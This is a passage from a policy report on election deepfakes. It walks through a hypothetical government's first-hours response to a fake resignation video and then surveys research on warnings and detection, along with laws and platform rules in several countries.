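The delay is usually worthwhile. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 30% chance that the caller is an impostor. Moving the battery for an impostor would do 100 units of harm, and a ten-minute delay would do 5 if the request is real. The expected harm is 30 units from acting at once (0.3 × 100) and 3.5 from waiting (0.7 × 5). Waiting is better unless the chance of an impostor is below about 5%.

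Now suppose his ministry has software like the system Firc and colleagues tested, and the caller passes. With the error rates from that study, the chance that the caller is an impostor falls from 30% to about 1%, which would justify acting at once. But if an impostor would be using a newer tool that fools the software half the time, the chance is still 19%, and the minister should wait. He can't tell which figure applies, but he can call Korvin's office, a check that doesn't depend on which tool an impostor has.

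If nobody answers by 11, he has to decide without confirmation. The battery should stay where it is unless he thinks ignoring a real request would be far worse than obeying a false one. He could also move something less important, or ask his own radar operators whether they see any sign of an attack.

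## What should a government or campaign do in the first hours?

A government should confirm where the leader is, deny the specific claim within about half an hour, and put the leader in front of independent reporters the same night. In experiments, a denial that names the particular video worked better than a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Nobody has measured how much harm each minute of delay does, so the times given here are a judgement.

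Suppose the country of Velmark holds a presidential election on Sunday. At 22:00 on Friday, an account imitating a national news channel posts a deepfake in which President Korvin, who is standing for re-election, resigns because of ill health and says the vote has been called off. She is at home and has no plans to resign.

| Time | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Save the video, its address and the view count | Duty officer |
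| 22:05 | Speak to Korvin and to a guard who is with her | Duty officer |
| 22:15 | Decide whether to answer publicly | Press secretary |
| 22:20 | Publish a short denial; ring broadcasters and platforms | Press secretary and colleagues |
| 22:30 | Confirm that Sunday's vote will go ahead | Electoral commission |
| 23:30 | Take reporters' questions in person, on live television | Korvin |
| 00:30 | Release the unedited recording | Press office |
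| 07:00 | Repeat the denial on the morning news | Korvin |

### Where is the president?

The press secretary shouldn't deny anything until someone has spoken to Korvin, because even a surprising resignation may be real. The duty officer calls her protection team on a number from the office's own list, and a guard who can see her passes her the phone. The officer needs the guard to confirm that Korvin is there, since a voice on the phone could be a clone, and needs Korvin to say whether she has resigned. Meanwhile, a colleague checks whether anyone has broken into the office's accounts, since the office can't rely on an account that an intruder controls.

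Running the video through a detector would add little. Korvin's own account is better evidence, and detectors do badly on the most convincing fakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) started with 16,038 generated videos and kept the 633 that all five reviewers had taken for real. On those, detectors' scores separated fakes from real clips little better than chance, and the detectors caught few fakes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the office cited one tool and a journalist's tool gave a different result, people would argue about the software instead of asking where Korvin was.

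Coding Rights' *Disassembling the Machine*, a guide for people campaigning in Brazil in 2026, advises waiting twenty minutes before writing a reply, because haste helps the attacker. This advice comes from practitioners rather than experiments, but it fits this timetable, in which the office spends the first twenty minutes on the phone.

Responding is harder when the president can't be reached. If Korvin is on a plane, her office can still publish a statement: "The president's flight lands at 23:10. Her office has received no resignation. A president can resign only by writing to the speaker of parliament, who has received nothing." This would all remain true even if she landed and resigned. The statement shouldn't call the video fake or say that she is well, because nobody has checked. In Gabon, the government's vague and contradictory accounts of Ali Bongo's health contributed to doubts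 about a speech he really gave.

### Is the clip worth answering?

A denial also exposes more people to the false claim. Suppose 20% of those who see the clip believe it, and the denial corrects half of them, or one viewer in ten. Suppose the denial also reaches a million people who would never have heard of the clip, and leaves 0.5% of them, or 5,000, wondering whether Korvin has really gone. The denial then does more good than harm only if more than 50,000 people see the clip (50,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5,000).

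When deciding whether to respond to a clip, a campaign should consider how many people it will have reached by election day on Sunday. A clip with 3,000 views at 22:15 will pass 50,000 soon after 23:15 if its audience doubles every 15 minutes. A false claim about the voting itself also justifies a lower threshold for responding, because a supporter who stays at home on Sunday can't vote later.

Canadian officials faced this choice repeatedly before the April 2025 election. Under the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, which dates from 2019, a panel of five senior public servants can make a public announcement if an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election. According to the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025), the panel considered each incident's reach, scale, credibility and lifespan, and how much it trusted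 the information.

A campaign on the Chinese app WeChat about the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, had high engagement, so officials described it publicly and attributed it to China. A network of websites recycling Russian state media had little engagement, so they described its tactics in general terms and didn't name the sites. When Chinese operations targeted Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate, officials at first spoke only about the general problem of states harassing critics abroad. They named his case three weeks later, after incidents had accumulated. The panel decided that none of these incidents met the threshold for an announcement of its own.

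The Canadian approach to amplification is sensible, but it would be too slow for Velmark. The panel decided on 17 April to publicise the operations against Tay, and officials did so at their next scheduled briefing, four days later. The same delay after the Korvin video would have pushed the announcement to Tuesday, after the vote. The panel could meet at short notice, so it might have reacted faster to a fake resignation, but the 2025 election didn't test that.

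If the president's office stayed silent, reporters would be writing by 23:00 that it had not commented, and some readers would take that as confirmation. But if an office denies every fake, people may assume that any clip it ignores is real. It can partly avoid this by answering obscure clips only when a journalist asks, and keeping public statements for claims about whether the leader is still in office or the vote is going ahead.

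### The first statement

At 22:20 the press secretary could publish this: "President Korvin has not resigned. She confirmed this to her office at 22:12. A video that appears to show her resigning is fake. Voting will take place on Sunday as planned. We do not yet know who made the video. She will take reporters' questions on live television at 23:30."

The statement begins with the truth, so someone who reads only the first line learns that Korvin is still president. The office calls the video false rather than a deepfake because at 22:20 nobody knows how the forgers made it. Officials in Berlin were too quick to blame a deepfake for the fake Vitali Klitschko. The office also admits one thing it doesn't know and gives a time when people can see for themselves.

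A leader who can film a reply immediately should do so, as Volodymyr Zelensky did. Otherwise, the press secretary should respond first, because that is quicker.

The office should publish the statement on its website and social media accounts, and also through channels that an intruder into its systems couldn't control, such as national radio and television. The electoral commission should make its own announcement about the vote, since Korvin is a candidate and voters may distrust anything her staff say about an election. Her main opponent would be even more credible if he said that she is still in the race, because he would gain from her resignation.

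Canada has had trouble deciding who should make such announcements. The Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations*, from an earlier review of the protocol, reports that critics wanted the panel to consist of eminent Canadians, such as former judges, instead of public servants. Another objection was that any intervention would do more harm than good. In March 2025 the panel proposed adding one eminent outsider, but not all the party and Senate leaders it consulted agreed.

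### Specific and general warnings

The statement at 22:20 debunks one video. Governments can also prebunk. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes two main ways to do this. An issue-based message rebuts a particular false claim in advance, as Ukraine's warning about a fake surrender did in 2022. A technique-based message teaches people to recognise common tricks, such as emotional manipulation.

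Many public warnings about deepfakes say only that convincing fakes exist. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* that such a warning made people distrust real political videos without helping them spot fake ones.

In the first of two experiments, run in 2020, 1,396 Americans watched a fictional politician say that doctors should have to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of the actor and half saw a deepfake version. For some participants, a message above the clip warned that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. It didn't say that this clip was fake. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for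 the real recording.

In their second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the position might have surprised them. The warning about deepfake technology was accurate, but it raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

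A general warning about deepfakes is a poor trade-off when most political videos are real. Suppose a voter watches 99 real clips and one fake, and a warning makes them ten percentage points more likely to reject each clip. The voter will wrongly reject about ten more real clips (99 × 0.1 ≈ 10), in return for a one-in-ten chance of rejecting a fake they would otherwise have believed.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life, because participants read the warning directly above the clip and answered questions immediately, whereas a voter may have read about deepfakes weeks before. On the other hand, voters see such warnings many times. Ternovski and colleagues tested only alarming messages and caution that other ways of informing people might work better.

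Warning people that a deepfake is present doesn't ensure that they can identify it. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the single fake, and nearly half flagged more than one video as fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that warning viewers about a specific video removed part of a fake confession's influence. They also tested a generic warning, which didn't make viewers more likely to think the confession was a deepfake but did lead them to judge the speaker less guilty. So a general warning can reduce a fake's influence, perhaps because it makes people give less weight to any video. Velmark's government has a strong reason to avoid that side effect, because it will need people to believe a real video of Korvin at 23:30.

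Lessons that teach a skill have had better results. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, including a list of common signs, a game and practice with feedback. The lessons improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in the real ones. That study used still images, but a researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot political deepfakes in video and audio.

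Similar lessons help against misinformation more broadly. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, surveyed 19,735 people about three short videos explaining scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. The videos made people better at recognising manipulation, and the campaign had reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes an experiment from July 2026 that briefed Americans on the strategies behind false claims. The briefing improved their judgement without making them more cynical, but they rated claims, not videos.

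The evidence on inoculation games is mixed. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites earlier criticism that these games increased general scepticism more than they improved people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. It warns that in Sudan they could add to scepticism about AI.

In the weeks before the vote, the safest message for Velmark would be that only the electoral commission can change the date and that a president resigns in writing. This would rebut the most damaging fakes in advance without asking anyone to judge a video, so it should do little harm to trust in real videos. None of these experiments tested a procedural message like this.

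Once the clip is out, a direct correction probably works at least as well as an earlier warning. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* compared the two in four EU countries and found that corrections did slightly better on some outcomes. But participants received the correction immediately after the misleading article, while many people in Velmark will see the clip on Friday night and the denial on Saturday, if at all. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* points out that fact-checks on social media often miss the people most vulnerable to misinformation. This is the reason to repeat the denial at 07:00, on radio and television as well as online.

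### Broadcasters, platforms and outside experts

The office should call broadcasters first, at 22:20, because they can act within minutes. An editor can keep the clip off air and run the denial in the next bulletin. In a country with a campaign silence, like Slovakia's, the office should ask the regulator well before the vote whether a denial counts as campaigning.

The office should ring the platforms at the same time but expect little from them that night. Facebook left the deepfake of Catherine Connolly up for almost 12 hours. In Velmark, the same delay would last until ten o'clock on Saturday morning. RTÉ reports that Jeremy Godfrey, the head of Ireland's media regulator, told a parliamentary committee that his office had also contacted the platforms, but to find out whether they had acted appropriately rather than to ask for removal. Velmark should decide beforehand who will request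 removal and who will check how the platforms responded, so that a platform doesn't receive two different requests at midnight.

Outside forensic experts are more useful on Saturday than on Friday night. The best-known service is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023 for journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders. A newspaper in Velmark could therefore submit the Korvin video, and the finding would be more independent of her office.

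WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that in the force's first two years, audio made up 64% of cases, video 31% and images 5%. In 36% of cases, even some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result, often because of heavy compression or a lack of suitable training data. In a third of cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts. The force takes on some of the hardest cases, so the failure rate would probably be lower for a random sample of fakes.

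By May 2026, about a third of the cases WITNESS received involved authentic material that someone had wrongly called AI, according to its *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). During Ghana's election, for example, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a genuine recording of his speech was doctored.

The force's capacity is limited. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who wanted to join, said that growth would depend on resources and on what its partners could handle. WITNESS's *News and Events* reports that its first regional force opened in Brazil in September 2026, shortly before the October election there.

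WITNESS calls its analysis timely but doesn't promise an answer within a set number of hours. Benjamin Netanyahu posted his café video on 15 March, and Chowdhury published the findings of three expert teams on 20 March, so the analysis and the article together took at most five days. Such findings could help settle an argument after the vote, but Velmark can't count on having them before Sunday.

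### A proof of life that outsiders can check

Korvin's appearance at 23:30 has to convince people who don't trust her staff. A video message from her desk would not convince them, because the forgers have just released a fake one. Taking questions over a video link isn't enough either, as Netanyahu's press conference showed.

Each feature in the table makes a different kind of forgery harder. Security staff may object to most of them, especially in wartime, but they can usually accept a weaker version.

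| Feature | What it guards against | Possible security objection | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters from rival outlets in the room | Footage staged by her own staff | They learn where she is | Two reporters, driven there without their phones |
| Several cameras, some of them the reporters' own | A fake that works from one angle | Wide shots reveal guards and exits | Guards approve the angles beforehand |
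| A live exchange with unplanned questions | A video made in advance | A live signal may reveal where she is | Broadcast after she has left |
| Mention of an event from that evening | Old footage | Rarely any | None needed |
| Release of the original file | Doubts caused by compression | Location data and background sounds | Forensic experts see it in confidence |

The reporters must choose the questions, and at least one should require a response that the leader's staff couldn't have prepared. A reporter might hand her a sentence that a newsroom has just sent and ask her to read it aloud. Another could ask about a football match that ended at 22:50. If she knows the final score, the recording must have been made after the match ended. It could still be newer than claimed, so a live broadcast is better than a delayed one.

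The original file should come straight from the camera, with no captions, logo or blurring. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video from a court case against protesters in Georgia that a detection tool flagged as AI. Experts traced the result to ordinary editing, which had blurred some sections and added a red circle to mark a detail. Other files reached the experts as recordings of a screen or loudspeaker, which had lost most of the traces useful for analysis. A signature on the file would help only with people who already trust the office.

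Wojciak and anlen also report that proving a clip authentic is far harder than proving it fake. A government can make authentication easier by archiving good recordings of the leader, because voice experts need genuine samples for comparison. Some of the experts' tools do poorly with languages and dialects missing from the training data.

If security staff will allow only one outsider into the room, it should be someone who would benefit from saying that Korvin wasn't there, such as a senior opposition figure. A leader who is ill should say so. Korvin could receive two reporters in a clinic for three minutes, and disclosing a stroke would explain a stiff arm that viewers might otherwise blame on software.

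One appearance in front of many witnesses is also better than a series of clips like Netanyahu's. Tal Hagin, the media analyst Chowdhury interviewed, advises giving detailed, well-sourced explanations that are easy to follow and don't lecture people. If someone claims on Saturday that Korvin's ring vanished for three frames, her office can explain once how video compression can cause this and refer further questions to the reporters who were there.

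A challenger's campaign can do much of this without a press corps. For example, the candidate can go to a local radio station at 22:45 and take any questions from the presenter and callers.

### Preparing and rehearsing

These steps can start at 22:05 only if someone has already collected the telephone numbers and agreed who may speak. Canada's panel met 17 times in the 15 months before the 2025 election. It worked through scenarios based on real incidents abroad and joined the election authorities for a half-day exercise about a fictitious campaign. During the real campaign, senior officials from the agencies involved met 27 times to review daily reports.

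The Privy Council Office says the exercises significantly improved the panel's readiness. This is the government's assessment of its own work, though the protocol also requires an independent review. The Office recommends building a permanent collection of scenarios. It also recommends translation support so that officials can reach communities that speak neither English nor French. Otherwise, a fake in a minority language could circulate for hours before anyone responded in that language.

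The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Protocol on the management of election disruptions* (2026) covers unforeseen disruptions, from natural disasters to cyber incidents. A hacked broadcaster could plausibly count as a cyber incident.

Taiwan's government, known for its speed, has asked ministries to answer viral falsehoods within an hour or two, using a short text and pictures that people can forward on messaging apps. In February 2020, a rumour that mask production would use up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, posted a cartoon of himself wiggling his bottom, with a caption saying that everybody has only one. The post also explained that masks and toilet paper are made from different materials. The panic buying soon faded, although it might have done so anyway. A joke would suit a fake resignation less well, but a short message that is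 easy to forward would help Velmark's denial reach the private groups where the clip is spreading.

Velmark could test its plan with an unannounced drill. On a weekday evening, an official outside the press office gives the duty officer an unpublished mock-up of the resignation video. The official times how long it takes to reach Korvin, agree a statement and get a broadcaster's night editor on the phone. If the duty officer needs forty minutes to find the guard's number, the government can fix that before a forger posts a video.

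## What do laws and platform rules require, and are they followed?

Most laws on political deepfakes either require a label or ban the fakes shortly before a vote. Label requirements are easier to defend in court, but campaigns and platforms often leave the labels out. Bans have a mixed record. A federal judge struck down California's ban, and South Korea's election commission enforces its ban mostly by asking for deletions.

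The table compares five measures. The last row describes a proposal that Denmark's government published in 2025.

| Measure | Who has to act | Satire | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of AI tools; organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes | Lighter label | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older tools) |
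| India's IT rules | Platforms and online AI tools | No exception | Platform loses legal protection for users' posts | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea's 90-day ban | Everyone | No exception, but the fake must look real | Seven years in prison or 50 million won | 29 January 2024 |
| Minnesota's ban | Anyone who spreads the fake | No exception, but the fake must look real | Five years in prison for a repeat offence | 2023 |
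| Denmark's proposal | Anyone who publishes an imitation without consent | Exempt, unless it is dangerous misinformation | Removal and compensation | Planned for 31 March 2026 |

### Labels in the EU and India

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI tools to put a machine-readable mark in the output. An organisation that uses these tools to publish a deepfake must add a label that people can see or hear. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the machine-readable mark doesn't count as this label.

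An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but according to the law firm Cobalt, it did not change the August date for labels. Tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the change that day. It is therefore too early for useful figures on how many toolmakers comply.

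In July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that give a video of someone resembling a politician speaking to an audience as an example of a deepfake. The publisher's intentions don't matter, so a party that fakes its own candidate has to label the clip too. Satire needs only a label that doesn't spoil the joke, if viewers can easily tell it is satire. A clip that is both satirical and informative needs the full label. Ken Paxton's advertisement with the fake James Talarico would probably need one, because it drew on real remarks.

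The largest gap is that the Act doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which under the guidelines include posting deepfakes on social media. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional. An unpaid activist who posted a deepfake of President Korvin resigning would have no duty under the Act to label it, although other laws might apply.

Platforms that only host a deepfake have no duty under Article 50 either. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. One measure it lists is prominently labelling deceptive media, which can cover cheapfakes as well as AI-generated media.

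Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code that the Commission published in June. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code's approach to marking has several layers, including digitally signed metadata. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but X and TikTok were not on the list kept by the European Commission (2026). Lufthansa and Bulgari are among those that signed the part about labelling deepfakes. No major political party signed that part, though parties have to label their deepfakes either way.

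India places nearly all the duties on platforms. According to SCC Online (2026), large platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer and label the post before it appears. The label and the metadata must be permanent. Platforms must block a fake that shows a real person's voice or statements in a deceptive way, even if it is labeled. This amounts to a year-round ban on deceptive political deepfakes. The rules exempt routine editing and changes that improve accessibility, but they don't mention satire, so whether a satirical clip is allowed depends on whether officials find it too absurd to deceive anyone.

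DW reports that platforms also have three hours to remove content after an official order, down from 36. In *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), WITNESS objects that the same deadline applies to child abuse and to alleged defamation, which takes much longer to assess. Users get no notice and no right of appeal when a platform wrongly flags their video as synthetic. WITNESS also argues that detectors are too unreliable for this job, and the tests on political footage support that.

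### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea bans making, editing, sharing or showing a deepfake for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote if it is hard to tell from reality. Open Net Korea (2025), a group that campaigns for free speech online, quotes the wording, which makes no exception for consent, so a candidate who campaigned with a realistic avatar of himself would break the law. Outside the 90 days, campaigns can use deepfakes if they label them, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*.

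The National Election Commission interprets the ban broadly. Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reports that even a slight chance of misunderstanding makes a video illegal. Ordinary voters can break the law by sharing such a video, and the Daeryun Law Firm says some of the reports the commission receives are about messages in group chats.

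The commission rarely seeks to punish anyone. At one count before the local elections of June 2026, it had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts, according to Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*. It had taken about one formal action for every 250 of those requests: 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation. One complaint, filed on 9 February, was against a would-be candidate who later withdrew. It evidently relied on a different rule, against spreading false information, because the 90-day period hadn't started.

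Press reports disagree about which South Korean election deepfake case was the first. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* covers a complaint over false images of two presidential candidates in 2025. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes fines of 5 million won (about $3,400) each for two people in December 2025. Daum calls the February 2026 complaint the first report to the police. These reports may be counting different things. The fines were a tenth of the maximum, and nobody in these reports went to prison.

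Open Net Korea asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban in October 2025. It has a reasonable case, because the ban covers deceptive uses and also honest ones, such as a labelled avatar of a consenting candidate. The government can reply that a simple rule is easier to apply during a short campaign, when officials don't have time to argue about each clip.

### American states and the courts

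Walker notes in her Axios report that the United States has almost no federal law on deepfakes in campaigns. By 2025 more than half of the states had laws on them, and many require labels on deceptive ones. The fine for the Biden robocall concerned its caller ID, but in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission also ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls. Callers who use them therefore generally need the recipient's consent. Federal law stops broadcasters from censoring candidates' own advertisements, so a television station can't refuse one because it contains a deepfake.

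The best-known court case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock advertisement in which a cloned Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed AB 2839 into law.

AB 2839 banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 120 days before an election and let people sue those who spread them. It allowed satire only with a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. That label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked most of it two weeks after Newsom signed it. He struck it down in August 2025.

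That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such fakes. He based the ruling on Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The two rulings did not affect a narrower California law that requires political committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements.

Minnesota's law is harsher because offenders can be sent to prison. It bans spreading a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent to hurt a candidate or influence the election result. The ban applies in the period before a party convention and once absentee voting has started. Kohls challenged this law too, with state legislator Mary Franson. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it. She found that Kohls was not at risk of prosecution, because nobody would mistake his parodies for reality, and that Franson had waited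 too long to sue. She therefore did not decide whether the ban violates free speech. X filed its own challenge in April 2025, which also relies on Section 230.

Even a valid ban may cover only a short period before an election. Since 2019, Texas has made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result. Paxton released his advertisement about two months before the vote, too early for the ban to apply. The Russian videos accusing Talarico of assault appeared two weeks before the vote, within the period, but their makers were out of reach of the Texas authorities.

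### The argument over free speech

The main objection to bans is that they let officials or judges suppress a political message during a campaign, often after a complaint from the politician it attacks. American law protects many false statements partly for this reason. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, and justices wrote in the leading opinion that the remedy for false speech is true speech. A ban can also discourage speech it doesn't cover, because people who aren't sure whether a joke is legal may decide not to post it.

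A disclosure rule is narrower than a ban because viewers can still see the clip and judge it for themselves. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), which also struck down limits on corporate spending. But a label that fills the screen suppresses a video almost as well as a ban. Walker reports that New York's Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican candidate for governor under the state's labelling law over an advertisement with no label, and that he called the advertisement satire.

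Supporters of bans reasonably reply that a true answer takes time to spread. A denial can't help someone who has already missed the vote, and a label removes only part of a fake's influence. This argument is strongest for banning lies about the voting process. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

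A ban limited to lies about how or when to vote would probably survive in court. It would cover the Biden robocall and the false claim that Ireland's election had been cancelled, and it wouldn't apply to Kohls. But it also wouldn't cover the Slovak recording, which smeared a candidate without misstating how or when to vote.

### Rights in a face and a voice

Another approach gives people a legal right over their own likeness. Catherine Connolly had no such right when a deepfake showed her announcing her withdrawal from the Irish presidential race. In Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*, the lawyer Jane Bourke lists the legal claims Irish law offered instead: defamation, privacy, copyright, and "passing off", which covers false endorsements. Each covers only some deepfakes. Copyright, for example, helps only if the person owns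 the original footage, which is rare. Law Society Gazette's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025) notes that Malcolm Byrne, a member of parliament, had already introduced a bill to protect people's voices and images.

Denmark's proposal would change copyright law to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's face, voice or other features without their consent. Caricature, satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or important interests. The person imitated could demand removal and compensation. A court case would usually take too long to help a candidate before polling day, but a clear legal right could make it easier for the candidate to persuade a platform to act quickly.

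The Danish right would last 50 years after death. If Indonesia had the same rule, Suharto's heirs could have stopped Golkar's video of him, and could block similar ones until 2058. California protects a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years, with exceptions for news, commentary and satire. In India, the Madras High Court ruled in 2021 that J. Jayalalithaa's right to privacy had not passed to her niece, who could not stop a film about Jayalalithaa. EU data protection law doesn't cover the dead.

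If the right to control a dead person's likeness passes to heirs, it protects well against misuse by strangers but poorly against misuse by the family, because the family holds the right. For example, a deepfake of M. K. Stalin's dead father praised Stalin, the kind of person who would hold such a right.

### What the platforms' rules allow

Meta's current approach follows a February 2024 decision by its Oversight Board about a real video of Biden, edited to make a harmless moment with his adult granddaughter look sexual. Meta's rule at the time covered only AI-made video that showed people saying things they hadn't said, so the Board let the clip stay up, but it called the rule incoherent. Meta then began labelling a wider range of AI content and stopped removing posts just because they were manipulated. It adds a more prominent label when a fake has a high risk of deceiving the public on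 an important matter.

Meta still removes a fake that breaks another of its rules, such as its ban on false claims about whether a candidate is running. The Connolly clip clearly broke that rule. Meta said the fake bulletin about a coup in France didn't break any of its rules.

In 2025 the Board considered a recording in which two Kurdish politicians in Iraq seemed to discuss rigging an election, much like the Slovak one. It decided that Meta should have labelled the recording, and should label every copy of a clip once it knows the clip is manipulated. Meta told the Board that it could automatically detect and label only still images, not video or sound. This was a serious weakness because voices are so cheap to clone. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026), a Meta executive mentions a newer public tool that checks whether an image came from Meta's own AI.

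TikTok has the strictest written rules. It refuses political advertising and requires labels on realistic AI content. It also bans AI clips, even labeled ones, that falsely show a public figure making an endorsement or that imitate an authoritative news source. The French coup bulletin first appeared on TikTok, even though it seems to be clearly covered by the ban on imitating news sources.

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic content and labels it more prominently in videos about subjects such as elections. It removes manipulated video that could cause serious harm. X may label or remove deceptive synthetic media that is likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm. Its rule generally exempts satire and leaves moderators a lot of discretion. In March 2026, X said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing scheme for 90 days for posting unlabeled AI videos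 of armed conflict.

Two companies offer tools that help public figures find copies of their face. YouTube opened its tool to creators in October 2025 and later to a pilot group of politicians and journalists. The user submits an identity document and a short video of their face, and software looks for matches in new uploads. The user can request removal, but YouTube may refuse if the video is parody or satire. Meta compares faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile pictures. It built this system to fight fraud, not to find fake speeches in ordinary posts. Neither tool would have helped with the Slovak recording, because it showed no face.

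### Missing labels and excessive removals

By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Rogelberg. Not all the videos without a disclosure broke the law, because some states require no label and many of the others require one only for deceptive content. Still, the high share suggests that campaigns rarely disclose AI unless they have to.

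In Indicator's 2025 audit, platforms labelled only about 30% of the test posts, but the EU's labelling rules did not yet apply.

No public source gives a typical removal time for a political deepfake. The Connolly clip stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and the French coup video for more than a week, and both were removed only after journalists asked about them. These are cases that reporters noticed, so platforms may have removed other fakes quickly without publicity, or never removed them.

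In India, where the law pushes platforms towards removal, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026). The figure covers every kind of content, and nobody has published the share that were deepfakes. Only Indonesia had more restrictions, with 20.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026).

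Most of the increase comes from the part of the February rules requiring platforms to find and block identical copies of anything they have removed on official orders. Meta says its software matches only exact copies. But the youth wing of the opposition Congress party told the Delhi High Court that Meta had blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that shared only the name or picture of the party's leader in parliament, Rahul Gandhi. Instagram also restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account for weeks. Meta opposes the petition, and the court has adjourned the case until 18 January 2027.

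If Meta had wrongly blocked even 1% of those items, it would have made 54,400 errors in six months. Official orders have also cut off Indian users' access to satire. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes how the Instagram page of a satirical party with 24.8 million followers became unavailable in India after a protest in July.

### What the law can't reach

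The AI Act applies to a foreign organisation that makes a deepfake for viewers in the EU, but regulators can't easily collect a fine from people who hide their identity in a hostile country. Sanctions have the same weakness. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation over election fakes, including a manipulated video used to accuse a vice-presidential candidate, but Storm-1516 still targeted Talarico less than two years later. Governments can still pressure the platforms that carry such videos, since those companies have staff and revenue within reach.

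Rules are also hard to apply to private messages, because the company running an encrypted service such as WhatsApp can't read what users send. It therefore can't label a voice note or find every copy. South Korea's commission learns about fakes in group chats when a member reports them. A law could force companies to scan messages on people's phones, but that would expose everyone's private conversations to a detector that makes mistakes.

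The law is weakest when a government makes a deepfake of its own leader. The EU's AI Act requires public authorities to label their deepfakes, but each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own agencies. The Act also doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government at war could claim that exemption for a synthetic address meant to hide its president's illness. Minnesota's ban applies only if the person shown didn't consent, and a leader's staff can say that she consented.

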